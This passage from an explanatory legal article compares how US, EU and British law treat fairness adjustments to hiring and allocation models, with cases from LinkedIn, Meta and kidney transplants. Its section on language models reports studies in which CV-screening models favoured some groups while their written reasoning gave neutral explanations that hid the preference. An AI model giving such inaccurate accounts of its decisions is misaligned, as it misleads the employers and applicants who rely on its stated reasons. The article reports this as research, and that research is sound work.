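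The four-fifths rule would lose its official status if the EEOC withdrew the Uniform Guidelines. Courts could still use the ratio, since they have never relied on it alone.

### What workers can still enforce

The 1991 Act is unchanged, and only Congress can repeal it. An applicant from B still has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court when the agency declines to act. The applicant then has no public agency to investigate and pay for the case. That is a serious loss when the evidence is inside a model, because a person rejected by software may not know how it scored anyone else.

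Age claims come under a different statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address. State law also still applies. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers on protected grounds. An employer that hires in several states may find it simplest to test its model against the strictest state's standard everywhere.

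No court appears to have adopted the Office's reading of Title VII so far. The case most likely to change the law is *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on 19 October 2026. It challenges race-neutral middle school admissions policies in a large Maryland school district (PRRAC, a civil rights research organisation, 2026; ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). According to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the ruling is expected to address the role of disparate-impact evidence and may affect employment law.

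The case again raises the question that the Court declined to hear in the Fairfax County case in 2024. If the justices hold that a neutral rule discriminates when officials chose it partly to change the racial mix, a public employer that picks the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models could be liable for doing what Title VII's third step calls for. If they uphold the Maryland policies, employers will have a stronger legal basis for narrowing a gap by neutral means, and the claim that the law leaves them no choice but a quota will be weaker.

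## How do European Union and British law treat the same adjustment?

European Union law permits measures that favour a disadvantaged group, known as positive action, but it would rule out a lower hiring cutoff for group B in most circumstances. The EU treaties and equality directives let member states adopt positive action but do not require it, and national laws differ on whether private firms may use it. Britain has its own positive action rules in the Equality Act 2010, which stayed in force when the country left the EU.

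### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. It roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, but the claimant does not have to show intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this discriminated directly against a man of 61, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. A lower cutoff for B treats applicants from A less favourably because of their group. An employer can almost never justify direct discrimination, so the cutoff is illegal unless it qualifies as positive action.

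Indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. In the US the worker has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, whereas in Europe the employer has to show that the rule was necessary, so a court can ask why the employer did not use a less discriminatory one. Europe also has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European courts judge disadvantage case by case, which makes it hard to turn the law into a fixed statistical test.

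The invented organisation's single cutoff selects 50% of A and 20% of B, so the organisation would need to justify it. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority staff passed a promotion test at about 40% of the white rate, the same ratio as in the example. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to prove why the gap existed, but the employer could still try to justify the test.

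An accurate score would probably be justified. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) note that courts may accept differences in education as a justification even where past discrimination helped cause them. They also cite *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme to make up for women's family responsibilities. An organisation with accurate records therefore has no general duty to offset a real gap. Whether it may do so voluntarily depends on the rules for positive action.

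### What the Court of Justice allows

The leading cases all concern women in public employment. *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), decided by the Court of Justice, arose when Bremen's parks department needed a section manager. A conciliation board judged Mr Kalanke and Ms Glissmann equally qualified. Bremen's law then required the department to appoint Ms Glissmann, because women held fewer than half the posts in that pay bracket. The Court ruled that such automatic priority was sex discrimination. It read positive action strictly, as an exception to an individual right, and objected that Bremen was aiming at equal representation instead of equal opportunity.

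Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court of Justice upheld a similar rule for promoting teachers because it included a saving clause. Women had priority over equally qualified men, but a man could still be promoted if something about his own circumstances outweighed that priority. The judges reasoned that equally qualified men and women do not have the same chances, because employers tend to promote men out of prejudice and a fear that women will interrupt their careers. This reasoning concerns biased evaluators, as does Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of shortlisting.

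In *Badeck and Others* (2000), the Court of Justice approved more ambitious measures in the German state of Hesse. The state could set binding targets for women's share of posts, provided that sex was used only to choose between equally qualified candidates and that other considerations, such as disability or long-term unemployment, could override it. It could also reserve half its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented. The court noted that training places were not jobs and that men could find similar training in the private sector.

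In *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), the Court of Justice set the outer limit on preferring women in recruitment. Sweden had created 30 professorships to get more women into senior academic posts, and its rules gave preference to a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference was too great. The University of Göteborg appointed Ms Fogelqvist to a chair although most of the selection board considered Mr Anderson considerably stronger. The Court held the rule unlawful and disproportionate, even for a small number of posts, but accepted that an employer may prefer a woman whose merits are "substantially equivalent" to a man's.

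Taken together, the cases let an employer prefer someone from an under-represented group if

- the candidates are equally or nearly equally qualified,
- the preference is not automatic,
- an objective assessment of each candidate's circumstances can override it, and
- the measure is proportionate to the disadvantage it addresses.

If the invented organisation's records are accurate, the equal opportunity rule fails because it gives 40 places to middle scorers from B, who have a 60% chance of success, ahead of high scorers from A, who have a 75% chance. The Swedish rule gave the same kind of preference. Hiding the preference inside a fairness constraint would not obviously help, since Weerts and colleagues say that any method which equalises selection rates between groups with different base rates creates a "hidden" quota.

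With 500 places the result could be different, because after selecting all 440 high scorers the organisation would have 60 places left for 260 middle scorers. Of these, 60 are from B and 200 are from A, and all have the same chance of success. A lottery would give B about 14 of the places. EU law could allow the organisation to give B more, but not to program the model to give B all 60. Someone would have to assess the middle scorers individually and be willing to choose a person from A.

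Real scores rarely tie exactly. Weerts and colleagues ask whether a woman who scores 0.90 and a man who scores 0.92 are equally qualified. They suggest treating candidates within a small margin, such as 0.05, as equal and giving preference only among them. The margin should reflect how imprecise the score is. An employer that chose it to produce a certain number of women would repeat the Swedish mistake. Human review must also be able to change the results, and Weerts and colleagues doubt that an automatic adjustment would meet this requirement.

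### The British version

The Equality Act 2010 treats recruitment and promotion separately from almost everything else, in section 159. An employer may prefer a candidate because of a protected attribute if it reasonably thinks that people who share the attribute are disadvantaged or under-represented. The preferred candidate must be "as qualified as" the rejected one, the preference must be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of treating the group more favourably.

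The ban on policies is awkward for software because a preference written into a model applies to every applicant it scores, so it is hard to describe as anything but a policy. Even the tiebreaker for the last 60 places would be legally risky if the model applied it automatically. The choice would be easier to defend legally if a manager compared two candidates, found them equal and then considered their group.

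An employer can't create ties by setting a low pass mark. In a 2019 case, Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, challenged his rejection by Cheshire Police. The force had treated all 127 candidates who passed its interview stage as equally qualified, then preferred some because of protected characteristics. An employment tribunal ruled in Furlong's favour, finding that the candidates were not equally qualified. On that reasoning, the invented organisation could not call its high and middle scorers "suitable" and then choose among them by group.

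Section 158 applies outside recruitment and promotion, for example to training, education and services. It allows any proportionate action that helps people overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected attribute, meets their different needs or raises their low participation in an activity. It does not require equal qualification or ban policies of favouring a group. If the 440 places were loans or college places, a British organisation could at least argue that the lower cutoff was proportionate. It would have to show why outreach or extra teaching would not be enough, and a lender whose new borrowers defaulted would struggle to show that it had helped them.

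### Accuracy is not a defence

An organisation might argue that it uses group membership only to make better predictions. The Court of Justice rejected a version of this argument in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive required insurers to ignore sex when setting premiums but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex affected risk. The Court struck down the exception with effect from December 2012 because it had no end date and so defeated the directive's aim. Britain changed its law to match. Insurers can no longer use accident statistics for men as a group, however accurate, to charge young men more for car insurance.

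Weerts and colleagues read the case as a broader warning against using sex as a proxy for things like life expectancy or driving behaviour. They conclude that adding points to everyone in a group would almost certainly breach equal treatment, even if it made the scores more accurate, unless the attribute that defines the group was itself causally connected to the outcome. The Court's stated reason was narrower, but the warning seems sound for employment, where statistical accuracy does not excuse direct discrimination either.

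There may be more legal room for a model that uses an attribute such as sex without making anyone worse off. Heart disease can cause different symptoms in women, so a diagnostic model that knows a patient's sex may be more accurate for both sexes. Developers can also give an under-represented group more weight in training, which sometimes improves predictions for that group without harming the other. If the groups have different base rates, this can distort the scores, so developers need to check them afterwards. Neither method avoids harm when places are scarce, because giving one group another place takes one from the other.

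### When an adjustment is not positive action

*The Neutrality Fallacy* argues that lawyers too readily treat fairness methods as quotas. Calling an adjustment positive action assumes that the unadjusted system is neutral, but its data, model or decision rule may not be.

The argument is most convincing when the bias is in the data. If supervisors underrated women, a model trained on those ratings discriminates, and an employer who corrects for this is stopping discrimination rather than granting a favour. The employer needs evidence, such as research showing that the recorded outcome is a poor measure for one group. Weerts and colleagues think the best remedy is to find a better outcome to predict, as with the health-care model that switched from predicting costs to predicting illness. They are sceptical of equalising selection rates, because part of the gap between groups may be real and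 the correction could go too far.

If the invented organisation's records missed one in five of B's successes, evenly across scores, a fair lottery would give B's middle scorers about 52 places. The equal opportunity rule gives them only 40, so it would be odd to call the rule a preference for B. If the records missed only one in ten, A's high scorers would still be the stronger candidates, and all 40 reallocated places would be positive action and unlawful under *Abrahamsson*.

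Even in the favourable case, a separate cutoff for B is open to challenge under the reasoning in *Test-Achats*. It corrects every member of B by the group's average error, including people whose records were accurate, much as an insurer judges each driver by the average for their sex. Retraining the model on better records avoids this problem because the resulting rule is the same for everyone.

Models can also be less accurate for one group than another. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, considered the dating app Breeze, whose algorithm might recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often. Breeze asked whether correcting this would be unlawful preferential treatment. The Institute said it would not, and that the company had to take measures. This opinion is the best official support for Weerts and colleagues' argument, but it does not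 bind the Court of Justice.

Weerts and colleagues' point about decision rules is their most contestable. Austria's public employment service gave less support to jobseekers with the best and the worst predicted prospects and described this as objective. Sweden used similar predictions to give more help to people with the worst prospects. Accurate predictions are compatible with both policies, so the choice between them depends on values. But that doesn't turn an explicit preference into mere avoidance of discrimination, and Weerts and colleagues accept that some such policies are still positive action. They also call the existing state of society a false baseline, which removes the distinction the Court uses without offering judges another.

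### Which fairness measures suit the law's aims?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means trying to change unequal conditions as well as treating people alike. They therefore distinguish "bias preserving" fairness measures, which take recorded outcomes as the standard, from "bias transforming" ones, which do not.

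A model that reproduced the invented organisation's records perfectly would select 60% of group A and 48% of group B. It would satisfy equal opportunity, because it would select every recorded success, but it would violate demographic parity. Equal opportunity is therefore a bias-preserving measure, and demographic parity is a bias-transforming one. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures because a model that copies past inequality can satisfy bias-preserving ones.

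This is good advice about what to measure, but a firm that enforced demographic parity with a lower cutoff would conflict with *Abrahamsson*, where the Court accepted the aim of substantive equality and still rejected the method. The Court suggested in *Badeck* and *Abrahamsson* that a safer option is to choose neutral criteria that generally help women, such as not counting childcare leave or part-time work against anyone, as long as the criteria are transparent and open to review. By analogy, a European employer can probably compare several equally accurate models, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups, and openly explain why.

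Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some algorithms discriminate directly. One example is a model that relies on a criterion corresponding exactly to a protected attribute, as pension age did to sex in the swimming case. Another is a model that learns from decisions influenced by prejudice. British courts already accept that a decision-maker's unconscious bias can be direct discrimination. Most lawyers assume that a biased algorithm discriminates indirectly, so its owner can try to justify it. The paper's argument therefore puts more pressure on organisations to repair their models.

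If they are right, an employer whose model learned from prejudiced supervisors could not defend it by showing that the scores were useful. It is less clear that a court would find prejudice in a model when nobody now using it is prejudiced. Under the argument about exact proxies, a model could also discriminate directly against A's applicants if it works out group membership from the rest of the file and applies two cutoffs, even though it never receives that membership.

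### The AI Act and sensitive data

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that develop high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit, to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against it. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or create an exception to discrimination law, so a developer who corrects bias with a quota can still breach the equality directives.

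To find bias, developers usually need to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to other AI systems and relaxing the test from strict necessity to necessity. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 and asked legislators to keep the stricter test.

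The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the extension and dropped the relaxation. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new Article 4a covers developers and users of all AI systems and models. They may use special category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access, not pass the data to other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. For anyone other than the developer of a high-risk system, the article creates no duty to look for bias.

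These conditions suit a developer who uses ethnicity to test or retrain a model and then deletes it. They fit badly with group-specific thresholds, because the organisation needs each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it uses the thresholds. The restriction on sharing may also cause problems when a software company needs data that its client holds. British data protection law similarly lets organisations use some sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity, but this permission does not cover decisions about particular people.

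Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment delays many of the AI Act's high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028. Until then, developers of hiring and credit systems may already use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require them to do so. The EU's equality directives and Britain's Equality Act still apply during the delay.

### One adjustment under three legal systems

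Suppose the organisation is an employer and B is an ethnic minority that is under-represented in its workforce. The table gives only the likely result of each choice, because courts have rarely ruled on predictive models.

| What the employer does | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers B's cutoff, although the records are accurate | Illegal if the score counts as a test, and hard to defend if not | Illegal, because B's middle scorers are less qualified | Illegal under section 159 |
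| Lowers B's cutoff because the records missed one in five of B's successes | Illegal if the score counts as a test, even if it improves accuracy | Unsettled; arguably not a preference, but it judges people by a group average | Unsettled for the same reason; as a preference, it would fail the ban on policies |
| Has 500 places and prefers B among equally qualified middle scorers | Probably illegal | Legal if national law allows it and individual review can override it | Legal in individual cases, but not as a policy |
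| Replaces the faulty records and uses one cutoff | Probably legal | Legal | Legal |
| Chooses the fairest of several equally accurate models | Probably legal, but under growing challenge | Probably legal | Probably legal |

The three systems mostly agree on the cutoff. They differ more over ties, where an American employer may have to ignore group membership and a European one may consider it if a person makes the final choice. They also differ over an employer's purpose. A European employer that changes its criteria to bring in more people from B can cite *Badeck* in its defence, but if an American employer states the same purpose, the displaced applicants may be able to use that as evidence against it.

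## What happened when real systems were adjusted?

Courts have rarely ruled on adjusted models, but organisations have used them for years. LinkedIn, Meta and the American transplant network each changed a system to favour under-served people, and researchers measured the results. Language models that screen job applicants also favour some groups, though apparently nobody chose that preference.

### Recruiter searches on LinkedIn

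LinkedIn sells a search tool called Recruiter. A recruiter enters criteria, the software finds the members who meet them, and a model ranks those members by the likelihood of a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a final step that LinkedIn added, which reorders the list so that men and women appear near the top in the same proportions as among everyone who met the criteria.

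Suppose 32,000 men and 48,000 women match a search, so that men are 40% of the pool. The software fills the list one place at a time. If either sex is about to fall below its share of the places, rounded down, the next place goes to that sex's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the best remaining candidate whose sex is not already at its maximum. The first ten names will be four men and six women, even if the model alone would have listed two men and eight women. Depending on the search, the rule can favour either sex.

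Geyik and colleagues say this roughly achieves equal opportunity, but their claim relies on the large assumption that everyone who meets the search criteria is qualified. If all 1,000 applicants in the invented example met the advertised criteria, the same method would give group B 20% of the 440 places, or 88, the same number it gets under demographic parity.

LinkedIn tested the change for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom saw the reordered lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Among the first 100 names, the under-represented sex's places rose from about 77% of its proportional share to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively changed by no more than about 1%, which could easily be chance. LinkedIn then extended the change to all Recruiter users.

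The only evidence about whether the change had drawbacks comes from the messages, which don't show whom employers hired or how well those people did the job. A candidate who dropped from the first page of results to the third would not have known, which may help explain why the change caused so little controversy. LinkedIn may have altered the system since 2019.

No court appears to have ruled on LinkedIn's re-ranking. It resembles the US Employment Service's conversion of aptitude scores, since both reorder job seekers by a protected attribute before an employer sees them. LinkedIn said it made the change partly because its customers wanted to find diverse candidates. That reason is riskier in the United States now that a federal appeals court has held that a bare preference for diversity can't justify an employment decision.

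### Housing adverts on Facebook

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook, under the Fair Housing Act. Its complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected attributes to decide who saw housing adverts, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta settled within days. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, gave up one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. It later chose to use the system for job and credit adverts too.

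The system compares the people who see an advert with its eligible audience, meaning recent users who fit the advertiser's targeting. If women make up half of the eligible audience's usual advert views but 60% of the views of one housing advert, the variance is 10%. The system then changes Meta's bids in the automated auctions for advertising space, so that the advert is shown to more men, fewer women, or both. As with LinkedIn, which group is favoured depends on the case.

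Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes. It uses this information to measure variance, but the software that adjusts the bids works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, without receiving any individual's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) objects that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using those attributes directly. Lipton and colleagues made the same criticism of race-blind use in general.

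The settlement set targets for the share of adverts that must come close to balance. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance below 10% by sex, and 81% by estimated race. Meta's own paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports significant improvements in simulations and live tests.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) carried out the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran the same adverts in pairs, one with the system and one without. The system reduced variance, but the adverts reached fewer people and advertisers paid more for each person reached. On a fixed budget, this means fewer people learn about the advertised home or job.

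They also found that Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. The targets count views instead of viewers, so showing the same advert repeatedly to a few men would count as progress. An advert with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets by applying the system only to small advertisers. The targets also allow levelling down. Suppose an advert has 600 views by women and 400 by men, and the eligible audience is evenly split. Adding 200 views by men would remove the variance, but so would cutting 200 views by women, which would not help any man find a home.

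Imana and colleagues tried splitting an advert's budget instead, and this reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The extra expense therefore came from Meta's design and was not needed to achieve balance.

An outside reviewer paid by Meta checked whether the company met its targets, but had to rely on Meta's figures and received no information about costs. When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, so unless the court extended the oversight, Meta is probably free to change the system or switch it off. It would still have to comply with the Fair Housing Act, but the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement and seems unlikely to sue over a return to unbalanced delivery.

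### Waiting time restored to kidney patients

Patients on the American kidney transplant list earn points for each day they wait, and waiting time is the main factor in their ranking. An adult's waiting time starts when doctors register the patient with a kidney function of 20 millilitres per minute or less, or on the day regular dialysis began, if that was earlier.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that a 1999 formula adjusted Black patients' results, based on a few small studies and a false theory about their creatinine levels. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were. According to the court opinion in FindLaw's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, the formula multiplied their estimates by 1.21. A Black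 patient whose result should have been 19 was recorded at 23, and so did not yet qualify.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the transplant rules, banned race-based formulas in July 2022. Its board then voted unanimously to restore the waiting time that candidates had lost because of them, according to UNOS, the non-profit organisation that runs the network (*Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). From January 2023, hospitals had a year to search the records of their Black candidates. A candidate qualifies if an old test result was above 20 with the racial adjustment and would have been 20 or less without it.

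The hospital checks only Black patients' records, because the formula had distorted only their results. Patients get back the time they lost if a test result shows the error, not simply because they are Black.

Dexter Welch, a patient in Tennessee, had such a result from September 2011, but the transplant list had counted Welch's waiting time only from the start of dialysis in April 2018. The correction added 2,417 days, or about 6.6 years. Welch received the credit in late 2023, after being too ill for a transplant for more than a year.

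Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of 181,314 kidney transplant candidates in JAMA Internal Medicine. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received waiting-time credits by June 2025, with a median credit of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then slowly declined. During the study, 7,484 of the candidates with credits received a kidney, though some would have received one anyway.

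Kidneys are scarce, so moving 21,119 people up the list must move others down. Khazanchi's team found no significant change in the transplant rate for everyone else, partly because the total number of transplants was rising, though some patients may still have waited longer. But anyone who lost a place to a credited patient had been ahead only because of the error, so they have a much weaker complaint than a displaced applicant whose records were accurate.

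The correction also missed many people. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some were not diagnosed until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. For others, the records of earlier tests had been lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre and found that 109 received credits, while 104 lacked the needed laboratory records. Requiring proof for each person prevents unearned credits but excludes people whose hospitals kept poor records.

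The lawsuits reported so far come from Black patients who say the formula harmed them. Word In Black (2026) reports that at least ten people have sued UNOS since 2023. In Welch's case, the judge rejected the federal civil-rights claim against UNOS but allowed one against the hospital to continue. In February 2026, a Georgia judge let a Black veteran's civil-rights claim against UNOS go ahead, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. The same month, Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles judge was considering whether one case could represent thousands of patients.

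### Preferences in language models

Some employers now ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read CVs and recommend whom to interview. Researchers test these models by giving them the same CV under different names, so any difference in the result must come from the name.

Earlier tests had found little bias once the instructions told the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the hiring task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with several that anyone can download, and gave each model four warnings against bias.

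With the added details, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations that did not reveal the preference. Removing names was not enough to prevent it, because mentioning a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse could have a similar effect.

Later studies mostly agree about women, though the size of the preference varies greatly.

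| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) | Otherwise identical male and female candidates, several models | Women 14.46% more likely to be hired |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) | Chance of a "yes" for men and women, 13 models | Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points; two showed no clear gap; one favoured men |
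| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) | Scores for identical CVs with male and female names in a Japanese setting, five models | Women scored 0.162 points higher, a small but consistent gap; one model's gap was not significant |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) | Scores under two styles of job advert, six models | Women scored 6.72 out of 10 when the advert used "agentic" language and 7.53 when it used "communal" language; men's scores did not change |

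Agentic language stresses traits such as independence and competitiveness, which people stereotypically associate with men. The last result shows that the wording of an advert can lower women's scores without affecting men's, but it doesn't establish that the models preferred men overall. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model named in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, was the only one in the study that favoured men and the only one that favoured white candidates.

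These results come from experiments, so they don't show how many real applicants have gained or lost an interview, but they suggest that the direction of the bias changed between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* finds that the models that favour women most also tend to favour Black candidates most, and suggests that alignment training, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour, may cause both preferences. If so, developers may have overcorrected while trying to prevent discrimination. The preferences would then be side effects, since nobody set a target or estimated how far the records understate anyone's ability.

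Telling a model to be fair can make its decisions less fair. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, one older model became up to three times as likely to hire women as men when given an instruction meant to reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing models' internal calculations. They compared each model's average internal activity for Black and white candidates, and for men and women, to find the patterns that represent race and sex. They then set those patterns to a neutral midpoint for every applicant. The gap in interview rates usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, and most models lost little general ability.

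An employer that uses an uncorrected model may be discriminating without knowing it. In Europe, a rejected man whose CV matched a successful woman's could claim direct discrimination, which doesn't require intent. In the United States, the employer could answer that it never meant to favour anyone, but that is harder to believe once the employer has seen test results like these. Without an affirmative action plan, it also couldn't rely on the defences available for one.

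### Correcting an error or seeking a balance

| Case | What set the size of the adjustment | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | The mix of men and women who match each search | Nothing in the design, though it has no effect when the model's own ranking is already balanced |
| Meta | The mix of people eligible to see each advert | The agreed oversight ended in June 2026 |
| Kidney list | Each patient's own test results | Hospitals finish checking the old records |
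| Language models | Nothing that anyone chose | A developer or employer removes it |

Only the kidney credit corrected a specific, documented error. LinkedIn and Meta aimed for a better overall balance. Meta was responding to evidence that adverts reached some groups less often, but nobody had shown which users had missed which adverts because of a mistake.

Transplants provide the clearest sign that this difference matters. The government's Increasing Organ Transplant Access programme, which pays hospitals partly by how many kidneys they transplant, had encouraged them to write "health equity plans" for closing gaps between groups. America First Legal, a conservative legal organisation, attacked this as allocation by race. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026) reports that the federal agency running the programme dropped the plans in June 2026.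 The agency said that decisions should follow the medical criteria in the OPTN's framework, which includes the waiting-time credit.

In a 2023 letter to the government, attached to its *Complaint* (2025), America First Legal argued that federal law requires organs to be allocated by medical criteria. The letter contained no objection to the credit, which had taken effect three months earlier. The credit is easier to reconcile with that argument than an equity target would be, because the credit depends on a patient's kidney function on a particular date.

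Other cases fit the same pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues corrected a measurable error in the health-cost model, which the manufacturer helped to confirm. Special purpose credit programmes that selected borrowers by race were meant to widen access for a whole group, and federal rules now restrict them.

LinkedIn is the exception, because it pursued balance openly and seems to have met little resistance. It acted in 2018, when American regulators were less hostile to such measures, and the people it moved down the list couldn't see that they had been moved. Similarly, people can't tell when they haven't been shown a housing advert, and job seekers couldn't tell that the Employment Service had converted their scores. A lack of resistance may therefore mean only that the people who lost out didn't know.

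There are few cases, and only one clearly corrected an error, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Whether an adjustment corrects an error or balances groups seems to predict the kind of complaint better than the amount. Critics of the balancing systems ask whether an organisation should consider group membership at all, or whether its target helps anyone. The kidney patients who sued accept that the formula was wrong, and dispute who should compensate them for the years they lost because of it.
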